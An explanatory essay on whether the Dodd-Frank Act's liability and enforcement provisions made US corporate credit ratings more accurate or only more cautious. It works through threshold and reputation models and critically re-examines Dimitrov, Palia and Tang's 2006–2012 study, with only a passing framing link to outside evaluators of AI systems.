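# Credit rating caution and accuracy after the Dodd-Frank Act, and what they suggest about AI evaluators

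## Credit ratings and what the 2010 law changed

A credit rating is a letter grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt in full. Credit rating agencies, or raters, grade companies, cities, national governments and securities that banks build from pools of loans. Three agencies, Standard and Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch, issued about 95% of outstanding ratings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024).

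In July 2010, after a financial crisis that many people blamed partly on inflated ratings, the United States Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act, one subtitle of which made credit rating agencies easier to sue and punish. Economists have argued since then over whether ratings became more accurate or merely lower. The answer matters to anyone who wants to put other evaluators under a similar threat, including the outside bodies that test advanced AI systems for danger.

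### The scale, and who pays for it

S&P's grades run from AAA, the safest, through AA, A, BBB and BB down to D, for default. Plus and minus signs mark finer steps, and each step is called a notch. The notch between BBB- and BB+ matters most because it separates investment-grade bonds, rated BBB- (Baa3 on Moody's scale) or above, from speculative-grade bonds, which traders also call junk.

Regulators helped make that line important. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began to use ratings in its rule on how much capital brokers must hold. A broker has to discount the securities it owns when calculating its capital, and the SEC allowed a smaller discount on those rated investment grade by a nationally recognized rater, as the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation* (2010) explains. Banking and other financial regulators also came to rely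 on ratings to separate safe holdings from risky ones. So a fall from BBB- to BB+ may make a bond costlier to hold, or drive some buyers away, even if it reflects only a slightly higher estimate of risk.

The borrower usually pays for the rating. In the decade before the crisis, raters drew 90 to 95% of their revenue from the issuers of the securities they graded, according to a figure cited in Guo's *Credit Rating Agency Reform*. Issuers pay partly because a published rating is hard to sell to investors, who can use it without paying. This arrangement gives raters an obvious motive to please borrowers. The law professor Coffee argued in *Ratings Reform* (2011) that many fund managers also like generous and stable ratings, because these let them hold risky bonds with high yields.

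### Two ways to be wrong about a bond

Suppose a manufacturer issues a bond and the rater's analysts hesitate between BBB- and BB+. If they choose BB+ and the company keeps paying, they have given a false warning. The company has probably paid more interest than it needed to, and some investors have passed up a sound bond. If they choose BBB- and the company defaults, they have missed a danger, and investors who thought the bond was safe lose money. The usual example of a missed danger is Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. None of the officially recognised raters downgraded it below investment grade until four days before its bankruptcy.

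Researchers need a cut-off to count these errors. In the best-known study of the 2010 law, *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, Dimitrov, Palia and Tang count a false warning whenever a speculative-grade issue does not default within one year. This standard is severe because a BB+ rating means more risk than BBB-, but does not predict a default in the next twelve months. Even a rater with perfectly calibrated estimates would produce many false warnings by this count. The number of false warnings is therefore hard to interpret by itself, and it is more useful to check whether it rises for borrowers of the same quality.

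### From mortgage securities to a new law

The ratings that failed before 2008 were mostly of structured finance. A bank would pool thousands of mortgages and sell claims on the payments in layers, with the lower layers absorbing the first losses so that the top one could get an AAA rating. According to figures collected by the Congressional Research Service, private firms issued $126 billion of these mortgage securities in 2000 and $1.145 trillion in 2006, and by early 2007 structured products brought in 53% of Moody's revenue.

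The new business gave investment banks power over the raters. Coffee notes that no corporate client had ever accounted for more than 1% of a rater's work, whereas a dozen investment banks underwrote over 80% of mortgage-backed securities in 2007 and could credibly threaten to go elsewhere. Coffee also cites Griffin and Tang's study of 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built out of other debts. Only 1.3% of those rated AAA met the rater's own default standard for that grade. Analysts had adjusted their models' results by hand, and 84% of the adjustments were upward. The raters also didn't check the loan data that went into the models. By one estimate, 36% of the collateralised debt obligations built on American asset-backed securities had defaulted by July 2008.

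Corporate bond ratings had no comparable trouble, and Coffee concluded that lawmakers could confine the more intrusive reforms to structured finance. Congress mostly did not do so, and the main liability provisions cover every kind of rating. Most of the evidence on the law's effects comes from corporate bonds, which are similar enough to compare and have good data. Their ratings were less inflated to begin with, though, so they are a slightly awkward place to look for improvement.

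### The five provisions that matter

Shortly before the reform, Coffee told the Senate Banking Committee that raters "do not face any meaningful risk of liability", as Columbia Law School's *Credit-Rating Agencies Must be More Accountable to Restore Confidence in Financial Markets* reports. Congress agreed. In its formal findings, which are in the U.S. Code, it described raters as gatekeepers, meaning private parties whose approval others rely on before dealing with a firm, and called for holding them to the same standards of liability as auditors and securities analysts.

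**Section 933: lawsuits and enforcement.** An investor who sues a rater for securities fraud must show that the rater had a culpable state of mind. The judge will dismiss the case unless the complaint sets out particular facts that support a strong inference of that state of mind. Before the 2010 law, those facts had to suggest that the rater's analysts knew a rating was false or recklessly disregarded its accuracy, and outsiders seldom have such facts. Raters had also argued, often successfully, that ratings are opinions protected by the First Amendment.

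Section 933(b), plainly aimed at the unchecked mortgage data, makes it easier for an investor to plead a case against a rater. Under the current U.S. Code, the complaint need only support a strong inference that the rater "knowingly or recklessly failed" to reasonably investigate the facts on which its own method relied, or to get reasonable verification of them from competent sources independent of the issuer and the underwriter. The verification can rely on sampling and need not be a full audit.

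Commentators sometimes overstate the change. The new wording governs what a plaintiff must plead, and pleading comes long before proof, but Dimitrov and colleagues write as though a plaintiff now has to prove only the failure to investigate. The stay on discovery, which keeps plaintiffs out of a defendant's files until the judge has ruled on dismissal, is still in the Code, though Guo treats the section as lifting it. The section improves the odds that a complaint survives that ruling, after which the plaintiff's lawyers can start reading the analysts' emails.

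Section 933(a) subjects raters' statements to the same enforcement and penalty provisions as statements by auditors and analysts. It also removes a protection for forward-looking statements, which can shield a forecaster unless the plaintiff proves that the forecaster actually knew the forecast was false. Losing this protection may not have hurt raters much, even though their business is forecasting, because it is doubtful how far they ever had it. The parallel protection in the Securities Act, under the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, covers only certain listed speakers, beginning with issuers.

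Section 932 of the Dodd-Frank Act lets the SEC suspend or revoke a rater's registration for a single class of securities, such as corporate bonds. The SEC could already revoke a rater's whole registration, but that is a drastic step against a firm the size of Moody's. To act on a single class, it must find, after a hearing, that the rater lacks the money and management to consistently produce ratings with integrity. In deciding this, it must consider whether the rater's grades for that class have been inaccurate over a sustained period, but inaccuracy alone is not enough.

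The same section requires raters to maintain internal controls over how they set ratings, publish the record of their past ratings, and disclose the data and assumptions behind each new one. A new Office of Credit Ratings within the SEC examines every registered rater at least once a year. Congress kept an older rule that bars the SEC and the states from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them.

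Section 939G cancelled SEC Rule 436(g), which had exempted the recognised raters from liability as experts. Before a company sells securities to the public, it files a registration statement. Accountants and other experts who certify part of that statement are liable to investors for false statements in it, and investors do not have to show that the experts meant to deceive. Experts can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds for belief.

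Section 939G was the harshest change on paper, but the raters refused to be named as experts, and corporate borrowers could respond by leaving the ratings out of their filings. The Paul, Weiss law firm memo *SEC Staff Issues Guidance on Use of Credit Ratings in Securities Offerings* (2010) explained how to do this and noted that press releases and term sheets could still include ratings. Speaking for the SEC's staff in *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market*, Cross (2010) expected no meaningful effect on the corporate debt market. If that is right, section 939G had little to do with changes in corporate ratings after 2010.

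In Section 939A, Congress told every federal agency to find where its rules relied on credit ratings and replace those ratings with another standard of creditworthiness. Mollengarden's *Credit Ratings, Congress, and Mandatory Self Reliance* describes the aim as reducing investors' undue reliance on a few fallible firms. Most agencies have reportedly complied, but the investment-grade cutoff of BBB- has remained in use. When the Federal Reserve set up emergency lending to companies in 2020, it asked for investment-grade ratings from the major raters.

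Regulation Fair Disclosure requires a company that tells certain market professionals something important to tell the public as well. Credit raters had an exemption, so companies could show them confidential plans and forecasts, but Section 939B ended it. The SEC's *Removal From Regulation FD of the Exemption for Credit Rating Agencies* (2010) makes clear that a separate exemption survived for anyone who agrees to keep the information confidential. Raters said that their contracts already contained such agreements.

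In *How Dodd-Frank's Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Ali, Li and Kyung report that between 2006 and 2014 downgrades became more likely to come in the days just after a company announced its earnings. They infer that companies had begun to keep bad news from their raters. This complicates any study of the law, because investors will learn less from a downgrade that follows public bad news, even if the rater has become no more cautious.

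### What was in force, and when

President Obama signed the Act on 21 July 2010. Congress gave the SEC one year to write the rules required by the rating provisions, but the SEC took four. It proposed most of them in May 2011 and adopted them in August 2014, according to the SEC's *Credit Rating Agencies*. The SEC's *Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2014) lists their effective dates.

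| Provision | When it began to bind |
|---|---|
| Section 933, lawsuits and enforcement | 22 July 2010 |
| Section 939G, expert liability | 22 July 2010, though SEC staff at once waived the disclosure rule that would have forced the issue for asset-backed securities |
| Section 932, power to suspend, annual examinations | 22 July 2010 |
| Section 932, detailed rules on controls, methods and disclosure | Mostly November 2014 to June 2015 |
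| Section 939B, private information | 4 October 2010 |
| Section 939A, ratings in regulation | Agency reviews due by July 2011, with some replacement rules arriving in 2013 or later |

Dimitrov and colleagues compare ratings from before the Act with ratings from July 2010 to May 2012. During those 22 months, raters faced a greater threat of lawsuits and sanctions, and perhaps had less private information from borrowers. They did not yet face the detailed rules on controls and methods, the part of the reform most directly meant to improve their work. Because raters could see those rules coming and the SEC's examinations had begun, the study cannot fully isolate the effect of the threat, but that is mainly what it tests. A finding of no gain in accuracy would therefore be weak evidence about the reform as a whole.

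### Why the penalties are lopsided

If the analysts rated the manufacturer's bond BBB- and the company defaulted, the bondholders have a loss, a document that called the bond investment grade, and a reason to ask what the rater had checked. If the analysts chose BB+ and the company survived, the bondholders have received every payment. The company may feel wronged by the low grade, but section 933(b) helps people who sue for securities fraud, and the company's complaint doesn't naturally fit that description. The First Amendment had generally been an obstacle for borrowers who tried other kinds of suit.

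The one plaintiff who might object to a harsh rating is an investor who sold the bond cheaply after an unwarranted downgrade. The Code's cap on damages allows for losses on sales as well as purchases. But this investor must prove that the rater's failing caused the loss, and would have trouble showing that there was a failing. Bonds rated BB+ usually survive, so survival doesn't raise questions about the rating as a surprising default at BBB- would.

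The Dodd-Frank Act penalises careless investigation and sustained inaccuracy, and a rater that is too harsh could in principle be guilty of either. Dimitrov and colleagues nonetheless call the penalties asymmetric, because they think investors and the SEC are unlikely to challenge a speculative-grade rating of a company that stays solvent. The asymmetry therefore depends on a prediction about plaintiffs and officials rather than on the law's wording, though the prediction is fairly safe.

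Commercial pressure favors generous ratings, because a borrower that dislikes its grade can take its business to a competitor. A former Moody's managing director testified that managers there expected to be fired over even a small loss of market share. Before 2010, raters faced almost no legal risk to offset that pressure. The Act added some, but it is unclear from the statute alone whether it added too little, about enough or too much. A rater has two obvious ways to protect itself from that risk. It can investigate more thoroughly, which costs money on every bond, or it can rate doubtful bonds a notch lower, which loses it some goodwill among the borrowers who pay it.

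## Why a threatened rater might warn more without knowing more

A rater can lower doubtful bonds by a notch without learning anything new about them. It only has to refuse investment-grade ratings at a lower level of risk than before. Simple arithmetic shows when that makes sense for the rater, and how it changes the record of hits and errors even though the rater's ability to judge risk stays the same.

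### Setting the threshold

Suppose a rater's analysts put the chance that a borrower will default at p. If they warn and the borrower survives, the rater bears the cost of a false warning, F. If they approve and the borrower defaults, it bears the cost of a missed danger, M. Warning has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F and approving has an expected cost of p × M, so the rater does better to warn whenever

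p > F / (F + M).

The right-hand side is the threshold, and it depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If F is 1 and M is 9, the threshold is 10%. If a new law raises M to 99, the threshold falls to 1%. The rater will now warn about every borrower with a risk between 1% and 10%, all of whom it would have approved before the law.

A real rater chooses among some twenty grades instead of two, but faces a similar choice at each notch. F and M are also the rater's own losses. F is mostly the goodwill of an annoyed client, and M is lawsuits, sanctions and lost standing. Investors and borrowers face different losses, so there is no particular reason to expect the threshold that suits the rater to suit them.

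### Caution and discrimination

Suppose a rater gives a risk score to each of 1,000 borrowers, of whom 50 will default. The scores of the 950 sound borrowers follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The scores of the 50 defaulters follow a curve of the same width centred on 2, so the two groups overlap. At first the rater warns about everyone who scores above 2. It can then either lower the cut-off to 1 or find better information that widens the gap between the centres of the curves from 2 to 3.

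| | Defaulters caught, of 50 | False warnings | Default rate among borrowers with a warning | Default rate among approved borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centres 2 apart, cut-off at 2 | 25 | 22 | 53% | 2.6% |
| Centres 2 apart, cut-off at 1 | 42 | 151 | 22% | 1.0% |
| Centres 3 apart, cut-off at 2 | 42 | 22 | 66% | 0.8% |

The lower cut-off catches 17 more defaulters but also gives 129 more false warnings. The rater is more cautious but knows no more than before, and the formula shows why it might make the change. In the original set-up, a borrower who scores 2 has a 28% chance of default and one who scores 1 has a 5% chance, so the rater should move the cut-off from 2 to 1 if M rises from about 2.6 times F to 19 times F. With better information, the rater catches the same 17 extra defaulters with no more false warnings. This improves its discrimination, the ability to tell dangerous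 cases from safe ones, which moving the cut-off cannot do.

More caution can still help the people who use the ratings. With these numbers, the lower cut-off reduces total harm if a missed default is more than about seven and a half times as harmful as a false warning. Raters that feared losing clients may well have set their cut-offs too high before 2010, in which case more caution would have helped investors even if no analyst worked any harder. So lower ratings after the law don't show that it did damage.

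The last two columns of the table show that when the rater becomes more cautious, a warning becomes weaker evidence of trouble, because the newly warned borrowers are mostly sound, and an approval becomes stronger evidence of safety. Investors who understand this should react less to bad grades and more to good ones, so market prices can respond differently to ratings even though the rater's ability to tell sound borrowers from risky ones hasn't changed.

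How far the two curves can move apart depends partly on how similar safe and dangerous securities look when they are rated. *When AAA Satisfies Nothing* (2026), a paper on structured finance, derives an upper limit on discrimination from the overlap between the two kinds' signals at that time. If they look alike, a penalty cannot make a rater tell them apart, though it can still make the rater more cautious.

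The rater's effort also matters. *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* (Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, 2013) presents a model in which a rating's quality depends on effort that nobody outside the agency can observe. In the model, errors are larger when the firm orders the rating than when investors do, and competition leads raters to cut their fees and put in less effort. If raters were putting in too little effort before 2010, a credible threat might make them work harder.

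### Morris's honest adviser

Investors know that borrowers pay for ratings, so they also draw conclusions about the rater from a generous grade. The threshold rule leaves this out because it assumes that investors take each grade at face value. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, analyzed how this kind of suspicion affects an honest adviser.

The title comes from the paper's opening example. A social scientist who is not racist has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, the policy maker she advises will think she is more likely to be racist and will discount her advice on other subjects. She may therefore recommend affirmative action against her own judgement. But the policy maker can foresee this, so he would not believe the recommendation even if she meant it.

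Another of Morris's examples is closer to credit ratings. An investor asks a financial adviser about a risky asset, which is equally likely to turn out well or badly. The adviser has a private signal that is right with probability γ, between one half and one, and she tells the investor "buy" or "avoid". If she is honest, she wants what he wants. If she is biased, perhaps because she has surplus stock to unload, she wants him to invest as much as possible whatever the signal. Her reputation is λ, the probability the investor assigns to her being honest. He invests more when he thinks success is more likely. After the outcome becomes public, he revises λ, and they play a second round with a new asset.

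It is easiest to begin with the second round, when the adviser has no further reputation to protect. An honest adviser reports her signal and a biased one always says "buy". Only an honest adviser ever says "avoid", so that word has its full effect and the investor puts the chance of success at 1 − γ. "Buy" could come from either type, and after hearing it he puts the chance at

(1 − λ + λγ) / (2 − λ).

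If signals are right three times in four, this comes to 58% for an adviser with a reputation of 0.5 and 70% for one with a reputation of 0.9. Both types therefore want to start the second round with a good reputation. In this model, the honest adviser wants one only so that the investor will listen when she has something useful to tell him.

Suppose the honest adviser also tells the truth in the first round. The biased adviser will not do the same, because if both types were equally truthful, saying "buy" would not hurt her reputation, and she would say it every time. So she must say "buy" more often than the honest adviser does, which means that saying it lowers any adviser's reputation, even if the asset does well. For example, suppose signals are right three times in four, the adviser's reputation starts at 50%, and a biased adviser always says "buy". A correct "buy" then lowers the adviser's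 reputation to 43%, and a mistaken one lowers it to 20%. Saying "avoid" raises it to 100%, whether or not the advice was right.

An honest adviser with a favourable signal must therefore choose between helping the investor now by telling the truth and protecting her own future influence by saying "avoid". Under Morris's formulas and the same numbers, if the biased adviser cares equally about both rounds, the honest adviser can be consistently truthful until the second decision matters about twelve times as much to her as the first. A large rater could pass that threshold, because it grades thousands of bonds and any one of them is small beside its future business.

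Investors can work all this out, so they discount the advice. If the honest adviser suppresses half of her favourable signals, an investor who hears "avoid" should put the chance of success at 42%, rather than the 25% that full honesty would imply. He will react less, which makes the problem worse, because a false "avoid" then does less harm and she has less reason not to give one. "Buy" also becomes more suspicious, as fewer honest advisers say it. Morris proves that if the future matters enough to the adviser, her wish to prove her honesty stops her advice from conveying any information.

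### From the adviser to the rater

Dimitrov and colleagues apply this to the 2010 law by treating a generous rating as the "buy" that arouses suspicion. Under what they call the reputation hypothesis, the threat of lawsuits and sanctions leads raters to rate borrowers lower than their finances justify. Investors then give downgrades less weight, and some of what the raters know never reaches the market.

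Morris's model fits well in one respect, because it requires a bias whose direction everyone knows, and the issuer-pays system creates one. If investors feared an adviser who wanted the opposite of whatever was good for them, an honest adviser would lose nothing by telling the truth. If they feared biases in both directions, an honest adviser could still be truthful in the simple game with two signals, but with a finer scale the advice would bunch in the middle.

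Morris's model fits lawsuits less well. A plaintiff needs a loss, so the legal threat applies to generous ratings that turn out wrong, while Morris's adviser can lose reputation for generous advice that was right. Morris shows that the adviser behaves the same way in the first round whatever makes her value her reputation, so the model applies to lost future fees as well as lost influence. But a fine after a default is not a loss of reputation, and the plain threshold rule describes its effect more directly. A rater could become cautious because of concern for reputation, legal penalties, or both.

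Another assumption of the model is that the adviser cannot prove what she saw. If she could prove it afterwards, concern for her reputation would keep her honest. Corporate ratings draw on published accounts, which anyone can check, and on judgements about management and strategy, which are harder to check. The SEC's 2014 disclosure rules expose more of a rater's data and assumptions, so they might weaken the effect that the earlier liability provisions set off.

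In Morris's model, concern for reputation can help or harm on balance. It makes biased advisers behave better (the discipline effect) and helps listeners find out who is biased (the sorting effect). These benefits work against the political correctness effect on honest advisers, and any of the three can dominate. The outcome depends on how biased the raters were to begin with. Corporate ratings were less inflated than mortgage ratings, so there was less bias to discipline and probably more honest advice to lose.

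Although people use the model to explain low ratings, in it reputational concerns cannot bias the investor's decisions on average. They can destroy information, but an investor who expects shaded advice corrects for it. A regulation with a BBB- cutoff applies to the published grade without that correction, so if raters shade their grades, borrowers near the cutoff are the most likely to suffer.

### When a lawsuit makes research worth paying for

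Morris takes the adviser's information as given, but a rater can gather more. In the example of the 1,000 borrowers, suppose the rater loses one unit for each false warning, and the law raises its loss for each missed default from about 2.6 units to 19. If the rater always picks the best cut-off, better information that widens the gap between the centres of the curves from 2 to 3 would reduce its total loss by about 45 units before the change and about 175 after it.

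So the penalty that makes a rater more cautious also makes investigation more valuable to it. A rater that would have skipped extra research costing 100 units before the law will now pay for it. If the research costs 200, the rater will only lower its cut-off, which takes no analyst time. Very large penalties undo the incentive to investigate, because a rater that warns about nearly everybody has little use for information.

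Goel and Thakor (2011) were the first to model liability reform for raters, according to Dimitrov and colleagues, who describe the result as a "two-edged" sword. Raters may respond to litigation risk with more diligence, which makes ratings more informative. They may also obscure what they know, and if investors sue only over ratings that prove too high, ratings will be biased downward. The first response is the disciplining hypothesis. The second produces much the same result as Morris's model, but without relying on suspicion about the rater's motives. In a 2014 follow-up, Goel and Thakor argued that higher litigation costs are unlikely to remove the bias caused by a coarse rating scale.

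The design of a liability law should affect how far it makes raters more accurate and how far it only makes them more cautious. Pacces and Romano (2014) argue that a form of strict liability, under which a rater would pay for errors without proof of fault, could make ratings as accurate as forecasting technology allows. Their scheme has safeguards that the Dodd-Frank Act lacks. It would cap damages by an objective formula, so that one wave of defaults could not destroy a rater, and correct for economy-wide shocks. Raters could also choose how much liability to accept for each prediction, and could opt out entirely unless regulators relied on the rating. This is a proposal, not evidence about an existing law, but it challenges the common assumption that harsher liability must make ratings more timid.

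### Ratings that regulators reward

The accounts so far start from the penalty for a bad rating, whereas the model in Opp, Opp and Harris (2013) starts from the reward for a high one. Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam describe that model in *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings* and use it to derive predictions about the Dodd-Frank Act.

When regulation lets a bank or an insurer hold less capital against a highly rated bond, that investor benefits from the high rating even if they know it contains no information. The investor will accept a lower yield, so the borrower will pay for the rating. Without that regulatory benefit, investors would ignore an inflated rating and borrowers would have no reason to buy one, so the rater could earn its fee only by providing information.

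Researching a borrower costs money, and some borrowers cost more to research than others. A company with one line of business in one country is fairly easy to analyse. General Electric, which Jankowitsch and colleagues give as an example of a complex firm, had more than ten business or geographical segments. Banks are even harder to analyse because they can change their risks quickly with derivatives, and the government may or may not rescue them.

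Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rater earns 8 from an informative rating, before research costs of 4 for a simple company and 6 for a complex one. It nets 4 or 2. If the regulatory reward lets it earn 5 from an uninformative high rating, it will inflate both companies' ratings. If the reward falls to 3, the rater does better to investigate the simple company, but inflation still pays for the complex one. A reward of 1 would be low enough to improve both ratings, while 4.5 would still be too high to improve either.

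Removing the reward can therefore improve ratings, but it may not improve them for the borrowers about whom investors most need help. Jankowitsch and colleagues treat the whole Act as a cut of this kind because, they argue, litigation risk also makes uninformative ratings less attractive. The Act's date is a poor marker for when the reward itself fell, because regulators were slow to remove ratings from their rules. The removal also affected insurers and mutual funds less than other investors, so the model implies a smaller improvement for bonds that these two groups hold.

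Most other rating models do not predict that reform would improve ratings more for simple companies than for complex ones. In some, borrowers shop around for the best grade but raters don't deliberately inflate, so reform should improve ratings across the board, often most for complex securities. A finding that only the ratings of simple bonds improved would therefore suggest that raters had deliberately inflated grades for regulatory purposes, rather than made honest errors while borrowers shopped around.

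### Predictions that separate the accounts

| | Disciplining hypothesis | Reputation hypothesis | Opp, Opp and Harris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating levels | Lower if ratings had been too generous | Lower for borrowers of the same quality | Lower where raters stop inflating |
| False warnings | No increase | More | No specific prediction |
| Price reaction to downgrades | Stronger | Weaker | Stronger for simple borrowers, perhaps unchanged for complex ones |
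| Price reaction to upgrades | Stronger | Unchanged or stronger | Stronger in principle for simple borrowers |
| Where the effect should be largest | Industries where Fitch has a large share | Industries where Fitch has a small share | Simple borrowers, and bonds whose holders lost the regulatory reward |

Lower ratings are consistent with every hypothesis, so they do little to distinguish between them. Upgrades don't help much either. Dimitrov and colleagues reason that a frightened rater may take extra care before an upgrade because an upgrade could get it sued, which would make upgrades more informative under the reputation hypothesis too. They also expect any effect to be hard to detect because upgrades tend to come late.

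The row about Fitch is based on Becker and Milbourn (2011), who found that ratings from Moody's and S&P got worse as Fitch's market share grew. Competition lowers the future profits from a good reputation, so a rater has less reason to protect it. If raters respond to the law out of fear for their reputations, Moody's and S&P should become most cautious where Fitch's share is small, because they have the most to lose there. If the law corrects inflated ratings, the correction should be largest where Fitch's share is large, because ratings were more inflated there. Since the two hypotheses predict opposite patterns, this comparison distinguishes them better than the overall change in ratings does.

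False warnings and reactions to downgrades can mislead, although Dimitrov and colleagues treat them as decisive. In the example of the 1,000 borrowers, suppose the law makes a missed default 19 times as bad for the rater as a false warning, and the rater responds with better research as well as more caution. With the centres of the curves 3 apart, its best cut-off is 1.5. It now catches 47 of the 50 defaulters, up from 25, but its false warnings rise from 22 to 63. The default rate among borrowers with a warning drops from 53% to 42%, so investors should react less to each warning. A researcher who looked only at these two measures would conclude that the law had made ratings worse, although the rater had become much better at telling the two groups apart.

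The improvement would show in the number of missed dangers, which falls from 25 to 3. Measuring discrimination requires looking at both kinds of error together, which is hard with corporate bonds because so few investment-grade companies default within a year.

The business cycle complicates the price tests further. Jankowitsch and colleagues point out that in several models, including that of Opp, Opp and Harris, ratings become more informative in a crisis for reasons unrelated to any reform. The Dodd-Frank Act became law as the economy was recovering from a crisis. If researchers compare downgrades after July 2010 with downgrades during the crisis, they may find that prices reacted less to the later ones even if the law had no effect on the raters.

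## The main study: US corporate ratings from 2006 to 2012

The best-known test of these predictions, published by Dimitrov and colleagues in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2015, compares ratings from before and after the Dodd-Frank Act became law on 21 July 2010. It covers the ratings that Moody's, S&P and Fitch announced on American corporate bonds between January 2006 and May 2012. Dimitrov and colleagues concluded that ratings had become lower, less accurate and less informative. They have reasonable evidence that ratings became lower, but much weaker evidence that they became less accurate, mostly because so few companies default that the study could hardly measure accuracy.

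### The sample and the raw figures

The sample has 26,625 announcements, 18,606 before the split and 8,019 after it. They include upgrades, downgrades, first ratings and reaffirmations. Dimitrov and colleagues started in 2006 to avoid the years when raters were still adjusting to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that followed the Enron scandal. They left out financial companies, private placements and Yankee bonds, which foreign issuers sell in the United States. They also dropped ratings of D, because a D records a default that has already happened. Every issuer needed published accounts and a share price, so companies without listed shares are excluded.

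The study averages ratings by numbering them from 1 for AAA to 21 for C, so a higher number means a worse rating. The average fell from 10.85 before the law to 10.13 after it, or roughly from BB+ to BBB-. False warnings also fell, from 44.8% of announcements to 39.2%. These figures alone would make raters look more generous after the law.

But the companies had also become healthier. The average operating margin rose from 17% of sales to 22%, and average earnings rose from 2.5 times interest payments to 4.3 times. Daily share price volatility fell from 2.9% to 2.1%. Ratings should have improved in such a recovery, and the question is whether they improved enough. The answer depends entirely on how one estimates the expected improvement, so the findings on rating levels and false warnings depend on the statistical controls.

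### Lower than the model predicts

Dimitrov and colleagues analyzed rating levels with an ordered logit, a standard model for outcomes that fall into ranked categories. The model adds up a company's characteristics, each with its own weight, to get a score for how weak the company looks. Cut-points divide the scores into grades. Fitting the model means finding the weights and cut-points that best match the grades raters gave.

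The characteristics here are operating margin, interest coverage, long-term debt, total debt, stock-market value, the share price's sensitivity to the market (its beta) and its company-specific volatility. The model also allows for differences between the three raters. Another variable, which equals 0 before the law and 1 after it, measures any shift in ratings that the rest of the model doesn't account for.

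The coefficient on that variable is 0.171. Coefficients in this kind of model are in log-odds, where odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds of a speculative-grade rating were therefore e^0.171, or 1.19, times as high after the law for a company with the same characteristics. A bond that had an even chance of a speculative-grade rating before the law would have a 54% chance after it. In the model, a drop of about 16% in the company's stock-market value would have the same effect. The estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level, though not by much.

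The published averages and coefficients also allow a rough estimate of how much the model predicted ratings would improve after the law. Multiplying the change in each characteristic by its coefficient and adding the results gives a predicted fall of about 0.65 in the log-odds of a worse rating. The unexplained shift of 0.17 toward worse ratings reduces that fall to about 0.48, so ratings improved by roughly three quarters as much as the model predicted.

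Nearly four fifths of the predicted improvement comes from two characteristics, stock-market value and volatility. This is a problem because share prices swing much more than ratings are supposed to. The S&P 500 rose from 683 at its low in March 2009 to about 1,100 by the end of July 2010. *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* (deHaan, 2016) notes that stable ratings are meant to reflect long-term conditions, which is useful for contracts and regulations that refer to them. If raters deliberately ignore part of a stock-market rebound, a model like this one will show unexplained harshness in any recovery, even without a new law.

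Dimitrov and colleagues added other measures that move with the business cycle, including GDP, the level of the S&P 500, its return over the past year and analysts' profit forecasts, and their results held up. This helps, but all the months after the law belong to a single recovery, and it is hard to use a handful of economic indicators to separate the effect of that recovery from the effect of a law passed near its start.

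If raters became more cautious after the law, they must have done so mainly by withholding upgrades or starting new bonds at lower grades, because there was no wave of downgrades. Among the rating changes with a measurable bond-price reaction, downgrades outnumbered upgrades by 2,170 to 1,216 before the law, while upgrades outnumbered downgrades by 835 to 671 after it. Such caution is compatible with the reputation hypothesis, although the usual example of that hypothesis is a rater that downgrades a sound company to protect itself.

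### What the false warnings add

The most quoted finding is about false warnings. Dimitrov and colleagues used an ordinary logit, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome, to model whether an announcement was a false warning. The coefficient on the period after the law is 0.607, which makes the odds of a false warning 1.84 times as high. For an average bond, the probability rose by about 14 percentage points. They concluded that later events did not justify the lower ratings.

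No bond in the sample defaulted within a year of an investment-grade rating, either before or after the law, so the number of missed defaults could not fall. If raters had become more cautious in a way that would eventually protect investors from a default like Enron's, this test would have counted any extra false warnings but could not have measured the benefit.

It also means that a false warning is almost the same event as a speculative-grade rating, since few speculative-grade bonds default within the year. Dimitrov and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is stringent. They got the same results when they allowed two years for a default, and again when they also counted only ratings of B+ or lower as warnings. The finding therefore doesn't depend on the cutoff between BBB- and BB+. But even with these changes, a false warning is almost the same event as a low rating, because most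 bonds rated B+ also survive for two years.

The odds rose by 84% for one outcome and only 19% for the other, which is surprising if the two are nearly the same. There are three possible reasons.

Defaults became rarer after the crisis, which by itself makes more speculative-grade ratings false warnings, but this effect is probably small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 47% of announcements are speculative grade in both periods, and that the share of these followed by a default falls from 5% to 1%. The odds of a false warning would then rise by only about 8%.

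Another possibility is that raters became especially cautious at the investment-grade line. They would have reason to, since a default just above the line is the one most likely to bring a lawsuit. The ordered logit assumes that the law shifted the odds by the same factor at every notch, so 1.19 is a kind of average over the whole scale, whereas the false-warning model covers only the boundary between BBB- and BB+. Establishing that raters were more cautious there would require running both models with the same controls.

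The controls were not the same, and this seems to explain most of the gap. The false-warning model leaves out operating margin and beta, measures debt and volatility differently, and adds return on assets, the ratio of book value to market value, the bond's years to maturity and the past year's return on 30-year Treasury bonds. The same rough calculation as before shows what difference this makes:

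| Change in log-odds after the law | Worse rating | False warning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from the controls | −0.65 | −1.05 |
| Unexplained shift | +0.17 (odds × 1.19) | +0.61 (odds × 1.84) |
| Implied actual change | −0.48 | −0.45 |

The two models imply about the same actual improvement. They differ because the controls in the false-warning model predict a much larger one. About a quarter of that predicted improvement comes from the Treasury return, which averaged 5% before the law and 13.5% after it. The Treasury return is the same for every company on a given date, so it can't show which companies were sound. Removing it, with nothing else changed, would lower the odds ratio from 1.84 to about 1.4.

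These calculations use sample averages and treat the models as more comparable than they are, so the exact figures don't deserve much weight. But I see no sign in them that anything other than the lower ratings increased false warnings.

 

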